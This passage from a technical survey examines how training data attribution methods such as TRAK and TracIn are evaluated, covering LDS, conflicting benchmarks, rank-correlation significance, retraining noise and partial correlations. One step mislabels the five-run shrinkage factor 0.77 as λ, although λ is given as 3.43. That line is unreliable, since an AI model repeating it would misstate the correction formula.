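TRAK can detect label errors without training for a different reason. It compares each example's gradient, which depends on the label, with the gradients of the whole training set. A 7 labeled as a 1 has a gradient that few other examples share, so it has high leverage even before training. TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of a single example's gradient, with no comparison to other examples. A randomly initialized network is no more likely to assign higher probability to the right label than to a wrong one, so TracIn's AUC for randomly flipped labels should average 0.5 over many initializations. The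 slightly better result in this experiment may come from its particular starting parameters.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues identify the same limit of LDS with a different argument. They note that LDS describes a class of training runs, while TracIn and some other methods describe one run, and they call for a measure that tests attribution for a single trained model without relying on a particular application. The further-training standard of Wei and colleagues is a candidate, but it measures the finished model's sensitivity to an example rather than the example's contribution.

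### Where the rankings part

In the untrained-network and proxy experiments, measures of usefulness and retraining accuracy mostly agree when they compare versions of one method, such as TRAK using one network or averaged over many. Chang and colleagues' fact-tracing results show the same pattern, since retrieval and tail-patch scores agree among gradient methods but disagree about BM25.

Methods that do well on one test often do badly on another. In Tailor and colleagues' experiments, TRAK did well at removal and retraining on CIFAR-10 but badly at finding backdoor images and at choosing a small training set. Their own InfoLoss found all of the backdoor images and caused the most errors of any method when they removed the largest number of CIFAR-10 images, but it was much worse than InfoGain at choosing a training set. The best of the established methods often beat InfoLoss too when the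 experimenters gave them a quota for each class.

Tailor and colleagues attribute this disagreement to what InfoLoss optimizes. It selects the images whose removal would most disrupt one prediction, while a good training set has to inform many predictions at once. The disagreement therefore does not indicate an error in either test.

The paper's removal test also ranked the methods differently across datasets. EK-FAC came closest to the paper's own methods on a set of clothing images, while TRAK came closest on CIFAR-10. On a text task with the language model BERT, EK-FAC led all methods when few examples were removed. A ranking based on downstream task success that agreed with the CIFAR-10 order would therefore have disagreed with the text order, even though both orders come from retraining.

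Results in other experiments described earlier similarly depended on the measure used. LESS distances predicted query loss much better than they predicted benchmark accuracy, and WildGuard was better than EK-FAC at detecting bad advice but no better at choosing which advice to delete.

LDS can also be low for scores that fit the retraining results as well as any fixed scores can. Heidari and colleagues fitted a linear datamodel directly to measured results and found an LDS of 0.341 with eight groups of training data and 0.032 with twelve, though the second figure rests on only two training seeds. LDS also uses only a predictor's single-group scores, so two predictors that account for combinations of groups could have the same LDS and recommend different subsets. Heidari and colleagues therefore measured selection separately, by retraining on the chosen subsets.

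### Too few methods to compare

Studies usually summarize such a comparison by ranking the methods by LDS and by task performance, then correlating the two rankings. With eight methods, the rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Even an observed value of 0.74 is compatible with a true correlation from below 0.1 to about 0.95.

Most studies compare fewer methods. A correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant with seven methods, and about 0.89 with six. In DATE-LM, the correlations between recall and removal are 0.72 and 0.58, from seven methods each, so neither is significant. The correlation of 0.83 between retrieval and tail-patch scores across six gradient methods also falls below the threshold. With four methods, as in the untrained-network experiment, no result can be significant, because two unrelated rankings of four items match or reverse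 perfectly in 2 of 24 cases, or about 8%.

Counting TRAK with 10 networks and TRAK with 50 as two methods doesn't solve the problem, because their results are closely related. More datasets help only if the experimenter compares methods within each one. If a dataset is easy for every method on both measures, pooling it with a harder one produces a correlation between the measures even when a different method scores best on each.

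The two measures may also test different scores from the same method. For LDS, a method estimates each training example's effect on a separate query. For label-error detection, Zhang, Deng and colleagues used self-influence, which is a training example's estimated effect on itself. A method could estimate one well and the other badly. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* also reports both measures, but it rescales the self-influence scores for detection. Its results show that one approach can be adapted to both purposes, but not that the same scores work for both.

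Studies also often average some methods more than others. In the proxy experiments, Zhang, Deng and colleagues averaged TRAK over five or ten networks but computed TracIn from a single checkpoint wherever they used it. Part of TRAK's lead in such comparisons could come from the averaging.

### How retraining noise shrinks LDS

Two training runs on the same subset produce somewhat different models, so LDS should compare a method's predictions with the average output over many runs. Experimenters can do only a few runs for each subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much using so few runs lowers the score.

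Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance of the true average output across subsets, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance between runs on the same subset. Their ratio, $\lambda=\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_F^2$, is the noise-to-signal ratio. Averaging $R$ runs leaves noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it adds to the variance of the outputs without changing their covariance with the predictions. The Pearson correlation therefore falls from its true value $r$ to

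$$r_R=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three standard combinations of data and model. The last two columns apply the formula to their estimates.

| Data and model | $\lambda$ | Share of $r$ left with one run | With five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| QNLI (matching questions to answers), BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

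The noise is probably smaller for the text models because each starts from the same pretrained parameters, while the image classifier starts from new random ones.

Vary and colleagues followed the CIFAR-10 training setup of Park and colleagues, who averaged five runs and reported an LDS of about 0.36 for TRAK. To correct this score for noise in the test, we can convert the rank correlation to a Pearson correlation, divide by $\lambda = 0.77$ and convert back, which gives about 0.47. The correction is approximate because $\lambda$ is a median over queries. By this estimate, noise accounts for about 0.11, or roughly a sixth, of the 0.64 gap between TRAK's reported score and a perfect score of 1.

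The shrinkage factor depends on the retrained models and the number of runs. It is the same for every attribution method, so it narrows the gaps between methods more than it changes their order. Suppose two methods have true correlations of 0.50 and 0.40 on CIFAR-10. The expected values are about 0.39 and 0.31 with five runs per subset, and 0.24 and 0.19 with one. The better method still comes first, but with one run its lead is halved, so chance variation in the choice of subsets can more easily hide or reverse it.

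The ranking of methods can also change when experimenters average scores over queries, because some queries are noisier than others. Noise lowers the score of a method that does best on noisy queries more than the score of a method that does best on stable ones.

The amount of noise in the attribution scores, by contrast, depends on the method. Vary and colleagues show that the effect of averaging over $E$ independent versions of a method follows a similar formula, with the method's noise-to-signal ratio $c$ in place of $\lambda$ and $E$ in place of $R$. If $c$ is 4, a single version achieves 45% of the attainable correlation and an average of ten achieves 85%. Comparing an average of ten versions of one method with a single version of another can therefore rank the worse method higher.

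Retraining noise also makes comparisons across datasets misleading. With one run per subset, a method equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and QNLI would seem almost twice as accurate on QNLI. Label-error detection has no matching correction, so a study that pools datasets could find that LDS and detection disagree only because retraining is noisier on one dataset.

The correction also reduces the compute needed for paired studies. Vary and colleagues estimated the noise from two runs per subset and reproduced the usual five-run LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models. They also corrected a smaller bias from using few subsets. With this second correction, four subsets were enough to estimate TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-10 to within about 3%, although each subset's output was averaged over 40 runs.

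### Isolating what attribution adds

Even if LDS and task success agreed precisely, similarity might have produced both. A partial correlation addresses this by measuring how closely attribution scores track retraining effects after removing what a similarity baseline can predict about each.

The experimenter needs three numbers for each of many changes to the training data: the effect that the attribution method predicts, the total similarity of the affected examples to the query, and the effect measured by retraining. Write $r_{ae}$ for the correlation between attribution and effect, $r_{se}$ for similarity and effect, and $r_{as}$ for attribution and similarity. The partial correlation is

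$$r_{ae\cdot s}=\frac{r_{ae}-r_{as}\,r_{se}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{as}^2)(1-r_{se}^2)}}.$$

Suppose attribution correlates with the effect at 0.50, similarity correlates with it at 0.45, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.80. The partial correlation between attribution and the effect, controlling for similarity, is then $(0.50-0.80\times0.45)/0.54\approx0.26$. Similarity alone explains about 20% of the variance in the effects, and adding attribution raises this to about 26%. If attribution had correlated with the effect at only 0.36, the partial correlation would have been zero, and similarity could have accounted for all of attribution's correlation with the effect.

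The sample here consists of changes to the data, so the experimenter can enlarge it without inventing new methods. A measured partial correlation of 0.26 is significant at the 5% level with about 57 independent changes. The experimenter needs about 110 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.26.

Retraining noise affects this test too, because it shrinks both correlations with the effect. On CIFAR-10, it would reduce the partial correlation from 0.26 to 0.19 with five runs per subset and to 0.11 with one run. The experimenter should correct both correlations for this noise before combining them.

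The choice of baseline matters even more. If a weaker similarity measure had a correlation of only 0.30 with the effect and 0.50 with the attribution scores, the partial correlation would be 0.42. The attribution method would seem to add much more, even though its scores were the same. A fair test should therefore control for the best available baseline, or for several. It should also control for training loss and text length where they could explain the result.

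Vary and colleagues have already done much of the necessary retraining and published the models' outputs. These cover 300 subsets with 40 runs each for CIFAR-10 and 400 subsets with 20 runs each for the two text datasets. A researcher could add up similarity scores over the same subsets and calculate the partial correlation for each attribution method without training another model.
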